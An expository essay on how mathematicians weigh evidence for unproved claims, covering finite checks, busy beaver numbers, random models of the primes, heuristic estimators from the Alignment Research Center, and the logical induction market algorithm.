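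The computer check that even numbers up to a limit are sums of two primes became part of a proof, although it proved nothing about even numbers above that limit. For Goldbach's conjecture itself, no theorem yet covers the large numbers. The closest is Chen Jingrun's theorem that every large enough even number is the sum of a prime and a number that is either prime or the product of two primes. Extending the computer check cannot eliminate the product-of-two-primes case from that theorem.

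### Checking at random

A theorem about complexity can also make a few random checks very strong evidence, although not a proof. Around 1980 Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel published versions of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. It applies to any polynomial, in any number of variables, that has total degree d and is not identically zero. If you choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a set of s numbers, the chance that the polynomial is zero at that point is at most d/s. With one variable this is the degree bound, since at most d of the s numbers can be roots.

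Suppose a student suspects that the determinant of a product of two matrices equals the product of their determinants. (A matrix here is a square table of numbers, and its determinant is a number calculated from its entries by multiplying and adding.) For 10 × 10 matrices, each side of the equation is a polynomial of degree 20 in 200 variables. No variable is raised to a power above one, so she could prove the equation by choosing two values for each variable and checking every combination. But there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If she instead fills both matrices with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance that a false equation passes is at most 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. The chance that it passes three independent tests is at most one in 125 trillion.

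The credence a universal claim deserves after passing a check depends on the prior and on the chance that a false claim would have passed. For most conjectures that chance is a matter of judgement, but here the lemma puts an upper limit on it. A student who began with a credence of 0.01 in the equation should raise it to at least 0.998 after the equation passes one test.

Without a bound on complexity, random checks support a much weaker conclusion. If a share e of the cases in some finite range are exceptions, the chance that m random cases all succeed is (1 − e)ᵐ, which is close to 0.05 when e is 3/m. After m successes, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of exceptions is below about 3/m. The 95% means that this method sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty, not that we should be 95% sure of this particular conclusion.

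If Goldbach's conjecture holds for a million random even numbers below 10¹⁰⁰, the share of exceptions in that range is probably below three in a million. But the range contains 5 × 10⁹⁹ even numbers, so there could still be up to 1.5 × 10⁹⁴ exceptions. A false claim about whole numbers may fail only once, and the chance of finding a single exception with this test would be about 2 in 10⁹⁴. Random tests work well for polynomial equations because a false equation has to fail at nearly every point of a large enough set.

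### A bound that exists but cannot be computed

If a search could refute a claim, then in one sense there is a limit up to which checking every case settles it. But no program can find this limit for every such claim.

A program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, try to write each as a sum of two primes, and halt if it fails. It runs forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true and halts if it is false. We can write a similar program for any universal claim whose cases a computer can check one at a time. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to claims of this kind about whole numbers, although it isn't usually stated that way. The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes is not known to be of this kind, since finding no more of them for a long time would not refute it.

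To measure the size of such programs, theorists write them as *Turing machines*, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. A machine's size is its number of states, which are roughly the rows of the table. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a small machine can run before it halts. The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. As Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) explain in *At the Limits of Computability*, an n-state machine that is still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. So if a machine with n states searches for a counterexample to some claim, running it for BB(n) steps would settle the claim.

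The hard part is finding BB(n), or any number at least as large. If a program could produce such a number for every n, we could find out whether any machine halts by running it for that many steps and checking whether it has stopped. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every machine, whether it halts, so no computable function is at least as large as BB(n) for every n.

Individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. In 2020 Scott Aaronson conjectured that it was, because nobody had found a longer-running machine in thirty years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025)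 confirms his conjecture with a formal proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870, every step of which was checked by a program called Coq.

"Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value" had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines halts. Running a machine is enough if it halts, but not if it runs forever. Most of the machines that run forever end up in a loop that a program can detect. For nearly all the rest, the proof uses a set of configurations that contains the starting one and no halting ones, and in which every step from a member leads to another member. It follows by induction on the number of steps that the machine never halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

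A computer can search 47 million steps in less than a second, but the next value, BB(6), is far too large to be a practical limit. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound built from three numbers. The first is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The second is a tower with as many tens as the first number, and the third is a tower with as many tens as the second. BB(6) is larger than the third number. In August 2026, Dos Santos and colleagues counted 1,094 six-state machines that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever. Researchers expect several of them never to halt.

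The known machines for famous conjectures are larger than this, though they have shrunk quickly. Leng (2024) used Lean, another program for checking proofs, to verify a machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and reduced it from 27 states to 25. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 21-state machine that Google DeepMind published in October 2026. For the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson's *Three announcements* reports a 744-state machine that he built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear in 2016. Joseph Shunia reduced the number of states to 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind to 95 a month later.

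These sizes do not make the conjectures any easier to settle by search. Anyone who knew BB(21) could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture, so finding BB(21) must be at least as hard as settling the conjecture. The Riemann machines run forever, but mathematicians know this from Alpöge's proof, not from any value of BB(95). The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified that proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

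Some busy beaver numbers cannot be determined from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. In October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov produced a 215-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose ZFC is consistent and could prove that BB(215) was some particular number B. It could also prove that this machine is still running after B steps, since that is a finite calculation. Together these would prove that the machine never halts, and so that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Aaronson conjectures that set theory without the axiom of choice cannot determine even BB(20).

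## How do random models predict values beyond the computed range?

For most conjectures, no known theorem turns a finite check into a proof, so mathematicians have to extrapolate to predict what happens for larger numbers. One common method is to use a *random model*, which keeps the known regularities of a deterministic object and treats everything else about it as random. Mathematicians can then calculate an expected count, or a chance of failure, for numbers much too large to test.

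In the 1930s, the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed the best-known random model of the primes. The model puts each whole number n above 2 in a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. By the prime number theorem, this set thins out at the same rate as the primes. If nearly every set made this way has some property, the primes plausibly have it too.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates the method with twin primes. If x and x + 2 each have a 1/ln N chance of being prime, and the two events are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. For N = 100 million this gives about 295,000 pairs, but the true number is 440,312. Part of the gap exists because smaller numbers are prime more often than numbers near N. Using each number's own logarithm raises the estimate to about 333,500. The rest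 comes from divisibility. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, while other small divisors reduce the chance somewhat. Hardy and Littlewood worked out the combined effect in the 1920s. It multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, giving 440,368, which is 56 too high.

Random models can predict values beyond the computed range because they treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this the *presumption of independence*. They looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments.

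### Goldbach's conjecture as a game of chance

A random model can estimate how many ways a large even number n can be written as a sum p + q of two primes, with p no larger than q. There are about n/2 candidates for p. If p and q each had a 1/ln n chance of being prime, independently of each other, about n/(2(ln n)²) of the candidates would give two primes.

But p and q are related, because they add up to n. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. Here q is odd whenever p is, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate doubles. For the divisor 3, suppose that n is not a multiple of 3. Two unrelated numbers both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For p and q to do so, p must avoid two of the three possible remainders, which leaves a probability of 1/3. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by 3/4. In general, an odd prime r that does not divide n contributes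 a factor of 1 − 1/(r − 1)², and the product 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … comes to about 0.66. The expected number of ways is then

0.66 n/(ln n)².

Any even number near n should have at least this many representations. An odd prime that divides n increases the count, because if p is not a multiple of that prime, neither is q. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, notes that multiples of 3 should have about twice as many representations as other even numbers.

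The number 1,000,000 has 5,402 representations. The formula, with a factor of 4/3 because 5 divides the number, gives about 4,600. Using each number's own logarithm instead of ln n raises this to about 5,420.

To estimate the probability of failure, the model also treats the candidate pairs as independent of one another. If each pair has only a small chance of success and the expected number of successes is m, the probability that none succeeds is about e⁻ᵐ.

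| Even numbers near | Least expected number of ways | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 1 in 22 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 3,459 | 1 in 10¹⁵⁰² |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10^(6 × 10¹⁴) |

In the model, the chance that an even number is an exception falls so quickly that the sum of the chances for all even numbers above 4 × 10¹⁸ is only about 1,500 times the chance for the first of them. The smallest even numbers are the most likely exceptions, so size bias favours the conjecture. Even after Cantor's table, which stopped at 1,000, the model would have put the chance of any later exception at roughly one in 20,000.

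The model's chance that Goldbach's conjecture is false, one in 10^(6 × 10¹⁴), is so small almost entirely because the model treats the pairs as independent, so it should not be taken as the real probability. If pairs tended to succeed or fail together, the chance that they all fail could be far larger, even with the same expected number of successes. Analytic number theorists have proved that the Hardy–Littlewood formula is accurate for almost all even numbers, meaning that the share of exceptions tends to zero, but this doesn't rule out a rare n for which every pair fails for some common reason. The model gives no estimate of the chance that such a reason exists, so a sensible credence in Goldbach's conjecture depends mainly on how likely one thinks it is that the primes have undiscovered structure.

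### Relations the model leaves out

Christiano and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty a model calculates, which they call chance, from the possibility that someone will notice a relation the model ignored. Noticing such a relation can overturn even a prediction with probability 1. For example, the crude estimate for twin primes also applies to pairs x and x + 1, and it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

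The relation that a random model misses can be much harder to see. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers by treating sums of two nth powers and single nth powers as unrelated. For n = 4 they get 2.8% before checking any cases, and accounting for various relations gives figures between 1.4% and 2.3%. For n = 3 the model predicts infinitely many solutions, but so thinly spread that only about three should appear with a and b up to a million. The model gives about a 5% chance of finding none in that range, which is hardly enough to reject it. Yet there are no solutions, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small solutions to start from.

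The same reasoning was right about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, but the random model predicts infinitely many, again very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest has d = 422,481, so a search up to d = 400,000 would have supported Euler's false conjecture.

Cramér's model also fails to predict the number of primes in short intervals, a question that seems well suited to it. The model predicts about (ln x)² primes between x and x + (ln x)³, and in a random set the ratio of the true count to this prediction would tend to 1 as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the count of primes instead exceeds the prediction by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often, and falls short by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often. The same is true for any larger exponent in place of 3.

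Maier's proof uses a large table of numbers. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to some limit. Numbers not divisible by any of those primes are spread a little unevenly, in a pattern that repeats every Q numbers. Maier takes a stretch that contains slightly more of them than average and makes the corresponding stretches from many successive repetitions the rows of the table. All the numbers in a column then leave the same remainder on division by Q. A column can contain large primes only if none of its numbers is divisible by any of the small primes, and each such column has the usual share of primes. Since there are more of these columns than average, the table as a whole has too many primes, so at least one row does too. Starting with a stretch that contains fewer of these numbers than average gives a row with too few primes.

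Cramér used his model to conjecture that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)² long. In 1995 Andrew Granville argued that, if the model is corrected for Maier's effect, the largest gaps should be at least 1.12 times as long. The highest ratio of gap length to (ln x)² that computers have found for primes larger than 7 is 0.92, so the data do not yet favour either figure.

### Counterexamples that theory predicts and nobody has found

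In the dispute over the Baillie–PSW primality test, a long run of successes conflicts with a random model. Robert Baillie, Carl Pomerance, John Selfridge and Samuel Wagstaff developed the test around 1980. It combines two conditions that every odd prime satisfies and very few composite numbers do. The first is a stricter form of Fermat's rule that an odd prime n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The second is a similar rule for Lucas sequences, which generalise the Fibonacci numbers. About 32 million composite numbers below 2⁶⁴ satisfy the first condition, but none of them satisfies the second.

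In 1984, Pomerance argued that there should be infinitely many exceptions, although extrapolating from this record would suggest that they are extremely rare or absent. He considered numbers n that are products of many primes p, and chose the primes so that, apart from factors of 2, each p − 1 is a product of small primes from one list and each p + 1 is a product of small primes from another. If n − 1 is divisible by every prime in the first list and n + 1 by every prime in the second, then n passes both parts of the test, given a few further conditions. Pomerance estimated how many such products there are and presumed that their remainders on division by the small primes are spread evenly. When the lists are long enough, the products vastly outnumber the possible combinations of remainders, so a great many products should have the right combination. He concluded that, for any exponent below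 1, such as 0.99, the number of exceptions up to x is greater than x raised to that exponent when x is large enough.

The record does not contradict the argument, which applies only to numbers far larger than 2⁶⁴. In 1956 Paul Erdős used similar reasoning about Carmichael numbers, which are composites that pass Fermat's test in every base with which they share no factor. He predicted that they too are more numerous than any such power. Only 20,138,200 of them occur up to 10²¹, which is about the 0.35th power of 10²¹. But in 1994 W. R. Alford, Granville and Pomerance turned part of Erdős's argument into a proof that there are infinitely many. This precedent makes it hard to dismiss the prediction about the Baillie–PSW test just because no exception has turned up among the numbers computers can check completely.

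### A machine that should run forever

Random models are also the main evidence about some of the six-state Turing machines that must be resolved to find the busy beaver number BB(6). A search found one of these machines, called Antihydra, in June 2024. Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and a score of 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the score if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and the scores after them are 2, 4, 6, 5, 7. The machine halts if the score ever reaches −1.

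Suppose each number is equally likely to be even or odd, independently of the others. The score then rises by half a point per step on average. Let r be the chance that it ever falls to one below its present level. It falls by 1 on the next step with probability 1/2. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must later fall by 3, which has probability r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the solution below 1 is about 0.618. From a score of s, the chance of ever reaching −1 and halting is 0.618ˢ⁺¹. After 2³¹ steps the actual score was about 1.07 billion, so under this assumption the chance of halting is about one in 10^(224 million).

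As with Goldbach's conjecture, the tiny probability depends on assuming independence. The sequence is in fact determined, and a long enough run of odd numbers would still halt the machine. In July 2026 BusyBeaverWiki still described BB(6) as unsolved, and finding it would require settling whether Antihydra halts. The researchers use "probviously" for conclusions drawn from probabilistic arguments like this one. By February 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, they had used such arguments to classify all but one of the known six-state machines of this difficult type as probviously halting or probviously running forever.

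### Belief as a judgement about reasons

Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, so it is not obvious what a mathematician means by calling it "almost certainly true". Gowers thinks she is judging whether there is a reason for the conjecture to fail. He relies on what he calls the *no-coincidence principle*, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the conjecture failed at some huge n, then n − p would be composite for every one of an enormous number of primes p. By the principle, there would have to be a reason for that, and nobody has found any hint of one.

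This account explains why some evidence is stronger than a list of successes. If we know only that Goldbach's conjecture holds up to a large limit, it might still fail later for one of the reasons that produce late counterexamples to other conjectures. Such a reason is much harder to imagine once we learn that large even numbers have many representations as sums of two primes. If the number of representations also closely matches a random model, the reason would have to explain why the model works so well up to some point and then fails completely.

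Gowers argues that the random model can support Goldbach's conjecture even though the model is a stronger claim, and so less probable. The model makes many precise predictions, about twin primes for example, which could easily have been wrong. Confirming them can raise the model's probability well above what we would have given Goldbach's conjecture alone, and the conjecture must then be at least about as probable as the model. This seems right, provided that the predictions test the part of the model on which the conjecture depends. Accurate predictions of how many twin primes there are give good evidence that neighbouring primes have no large unknown relations on average, but weaker evidence that no even number is an exception to the conjecture.

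Gowers applies the principle to the digits of pi too. A bias in them would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. He sees a difficulty in the number e^(π√163), which is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Someone who calculated e^(π√163) to twelve decimal places would naturally take it for a whole number. It is the sum of a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms, which explains both why the pattern appears and why it ends. Gowers answers that in pi a pattern would have to begin only after trillions of digits without one, and that this is harder to explain.

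Under the no-coincidence principle, the problem of probability recurs for reasons, because a reason of the required kind also either exists or does not. Gowers responds by treating the supposed coincidence as a member of a class in which few members have turned out to have reasons. But the choice of class depends on what a person knows. Someone who knew no number theory would class e^(π√163) with arbitrary combinations of familiar constants, and would reasonably but wrongly be confident that it is not within a trillionth of a whole number. The principle also rests on experience of past coincidences, so Gowers's account still relies on induction, though over mathematical explanations instead of numbers.

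### Trying to write the rules down

Christiano and colleagues would like to have a program that assesses arguments such as the Goldbach calculation, much as a proof checker assesses proofs. Their *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. It has to accept a set because arguments that fall short of proof can point in different directions. They suggest six conditions for a good estimator:

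- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Any proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps its estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

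The fourth and sixth conditions are informal because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or two quantities apparently unrelated. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six.

One proposed test case is estimating the share of inputs for which a logic circuit outputs 1. A circuit turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1 by passing it through simple gates. The easiest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent and multiplies probabilities. For one example circuit with three inputs, this gives 30/64, but the true share is 2/8 because two of the gates depend on a common input. A good estimator would correct its answer when given an argument that showed this dependence.

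One could also run the circuit on random inputs and count. This works well for most purposes, but it cannot measure very small probabilities. Distinguishing a share of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Sampling also doesn't show why the answer is what it is. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu developed these ideas, explains the difference with a function of n bits. Suppose a general argument suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The kind of estimator the researchers want would give 100/2ⁿ, because only a hundred of the 2ⁿ values are known and no argument connects them with the rest. Such an estimator would do no enumerative induction, so it would be a poor guide for a mathematician who has a long table and no theory.

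The hardest problem is to accept good arguments without accepting spurious ones. Take a sum of 1,000 terms, each either +1 or −1, with no known pattern. The sensible first estimate is 0. If half the terms are in fact +1, someone could prove the values of those 500 and leave out the rest. Every proof would be correct, but the estimate would rise to 500 although the true sum is 0. Random models of the primes have a similar weakness. Cramér's model improves when we add the fact that only one prime is even, but if we can add any provable facts we like and treat everything else as random, we can reach any conclusion by choosing the right facts. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an estimator that stays near the right value once it has been given a good argument, whatever misleading arguments follow. They believed that every fully precise estimator then available would accept some spurious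 arguments. The most general estimator they built sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Unpredictable errors

If an estimator's errors are predictable, it should already have corrected for them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) try to make this exact in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations the estimate is 78, the true sum. Before each calculation, the expected change in the estimate should be zero.

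In general, write G(Y | A) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments A, and let B be a smaller set taken from A. The condition is

G(G(Y | A) | B) = G(Y | B).

So the estimator's current estimate must equal its estimate of what it would output given more arguments. A related condition requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between the error in one of its estimates and its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or fewer.

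Both conditions have a loophole. A program could satisfy the first without improving any estimate, by recognising expressions that contain its own estimates and treating them as a special case. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an external standard, under which errors must average zero over a specified collection of problems and must not be predictable from certain simple quantities. This standard is harder to cheat but can be too hard to meet. One basic problem is to estimate the average product of related normally distributed quantities. Computing a suitable estimate for it from a weighted sum of the simple quantities used in the standard is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. Computer scientists think no efficient program can do this. Approximately accurate estimates are easier to compute, at least in some cases.

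### Coincidences in circuits and neural networks

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a conjecture that somebody might refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which map different strings of 3n bits to different strings of 3n bits. A circuit is exceptional if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output with the same ending. The expected number of such outputs is 2ⁿ, so by the same calculation as for Goldbach's conjecture, the chance of none is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, this is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

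Some circuits are exceptional anyway. One that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 can't turn an input ending in zeros into an output ending in zeros, because the final zeros become ones. The conjecture is that every exceptional circuit has a reason of reasonable length that an efficient program could check. The program would be allowed some mistakes, but for 99% of random circuits it should reject every purported reason. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a solution to a puzzle is easy to check, the absence of any solution also has a short proof. Most computer scientists doubt this. The weaker version is still open. The center expects that even if it is true, the usual axioms of set theory probably can't prove it, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that are exceptional by chance.

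The Alignment Research Center is interested in circuits because it hopes to analyse neural networks in the same way. Some failures of an AI system might be disastrous but too rare to find by sampling. The center gives the example of a failure requiring three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the failure's probability, but someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million trials in all. The center now works from the conjecture that, for any network, a suitable explanation would let such a structural method do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that this idea produced many of the center's recent technical problems.

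Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. Wide, deep networks with suitable settings do this exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They propose these networks as a new setting for the conjecture, where the coincidence is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. If the conjecture fails in this setting, there may be many networks with rare behaviour that nobody can explain.

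Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates each layer's distribution from the one before, tracking averages, pairwise relations and, when more accuracy is needed, relations among larger groups of units. For networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomials, they proved that the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling across amounts of computation spanning a factor of ten million, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the error. The advantage was greatest for rare events. However, the presumption of independence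 suits random weights unusually well. Training creates relations among the weights, so applying the method to trained networks would require arguments that identify those relations.

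## Can an algorithm learn to assign good probabilities to uncomputed results?

Someone has to supply a heuristic estimator with arguments. A more ambitious program would assign a credence to every mathematical statement without such help and improve its credences as it computes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, trace the problem to the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking. They suggest tolerating some incoherence in credences about mathematics and measuring its degree. Their measure can be used to compare incoherent sets of credences, but it doesn't produce good ones.

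### What earlier proposals achieved

Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, sketched a rigorous way for a bounded reasoner to hold credences about pure arithmetic. He applied the rules of probability only to a limited set of statements. This lets the reasoner give a distant digit of pi a one in ten chance of being a 7, but it also allows nine in ten, because the rules restrict how credences relate to each other and leave most of the individual values open.

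Marcus Hutter and colleagues wanted priors under which checked cases can confirm a universal claim, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that such priors exist. They rely on a condition that Gaifman had proposed in 1964: the probability of a universal claim must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases all hold. After n successes, the credence in the claim is

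P(claim) / P(first n cases).

As n grows, the denominator of this fraction falls towards the numerator, so the credence in the claim approaches 1 if the claim had any positive probability at the start. This cannot happen under Laplace's rule.

In arithmetic, though, Gaifman's condition is far too strong. A calculation can prove each true instance of Goldbach's conjecture, so a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every true instance and to every finite set of them. If the conjecture is true, the limit of these probabilities is also 1, so the condition requires the reasoner to be certain of the conjecture before checking any instance. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that the condition forces the reasoner to give probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No program can compute or even approximate such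 an assignment.

Dropping the condition helps only a little. Mercier and colleagues show that a program can then produce estimates for each statement that eventually converge to a coherent probability. But nothing guarantees at any stage how close the current estimate is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. They also prove that no program can do better while giving every theorem a probability of 1, and they consider such probabilities useless to finite beings. That verdict is fair if the early estimates can be arbitrary, but the limitation would matter less if they were good.

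*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposed the Benford test as a minimum standard for early estimates. The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows very fast. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. The question is whether the nth number begins with the digit 1, and no practical calculation can answer it from the third number onwards.

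By Benford's law, numbers that spread over many orders of magnitude begin with 1 about 30.1% of the time, or more exactly with frequency log₁₀ 2. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it quickly assigns to "the nth number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. A program could pass simply by having this number built in, so a generalised test requires the right frequency on every sequence of statements whose truth looks like tosses of a biased coin. The 2015 paper gives an algorithm that passes this harder test. But a program that passes it could still, on other questions, assign probability 0.9 to each of two contradictory statements.

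### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a single requirement that produces sensible frequencies and, in the long run, coherence. The paper treats a credence as a price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.3 is an offer to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The requirement is, roughly, that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from these offers.

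The reasoner receives theorems from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite list of proved statements each day, always including the earlier ones. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every statement.

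A *trader* is a program that writes a trading strategy each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on all prices up to and including that day's. The program must write its strategy for day n in a number of steps limited by some polynomial in n, such as 5n³. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices.

Traders often hold shares in statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every *world* that is still open. A world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is still open if it agrees with the theorems revealed so far. Buying s shares of a statement at price p changes the trader's wealth by s(1 − p) in worlds where the statement is true and by −sp in worlds where it is false. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*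 (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof arrived, their prices would predict only whether a statement is provable.

A trader *exploits* the prices if its wealth, across all days and all the worlds not yet ruled out on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would risk money only until the proof arrived, and each share bought after that would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. A trader can also profit from statements that the axioms don't prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list of theorems, at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the shares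 are worth at least $10.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that meets this requirement. Each day the program combines many traders' strategies into one, then looks for prices at which the combined strategy gains almost nothing.

With a single statement, it is easy to find a price at which the traders' purchases and sales cancel out. Suppose one trader buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, so it sells when p is above 0.6, and a second trader buys 0.9 − p shares. If the first trader has twice the weight of the second, their combined trades cancel out at a price of 0.7.

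With many statements, the trades in one may depend on the prices of others. The algorithm then uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined strategy would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never moves it above 1 or below 0. This rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. If the strategy buys shares in a statement at those prices, the statement's price must be 1, and if it sells them, the price must be 0. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

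The algorithm approximates these prices by trying one set of fractions after another. It accepts a set if the combined strategy can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The combined strategy therefore gains less than $1 over all the days.

Continuity matters because a statement can refer to its own price, as in "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always profit, so no price could balance the market. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such statements, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether the price will be above or below 50 cents.

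A trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the profits of better traders, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any trade that would take the trader's total loss beyond b in some open world, and it stops a trader that has already lost b. A trader that never risks as much as b is unaffected.

The combined strategy eventually includes every efficient trader. The algorithm numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and trader k joins on day k. The strategy includes one version of each trader for every whole-number budget, and the version of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, they can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b.

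No efficient trader can exploit the prices. If one could, one of its budgeted versions could too. The combined strategy would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains, minus at most $2 for the losses of all the others, so its own gains would be unlimited. But the algorithm chose prices that keep those gains below $1.

### One sequence over many days

Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs for a very long time and then outputs a number that is always even, although nobody has a general proof of this. Let Eₙ be the statement "the output for n is even." Running the program to the end proves Eₙ. Say the proofs of E₁, E₂ and E₃ arrive on days 1, 10 and 100, and each later proof takes ten times as long as the one before. By day 100 the deductive process has proved only three of these statements, and it will not prove E₁₀₀ until day 10⁹⁹.

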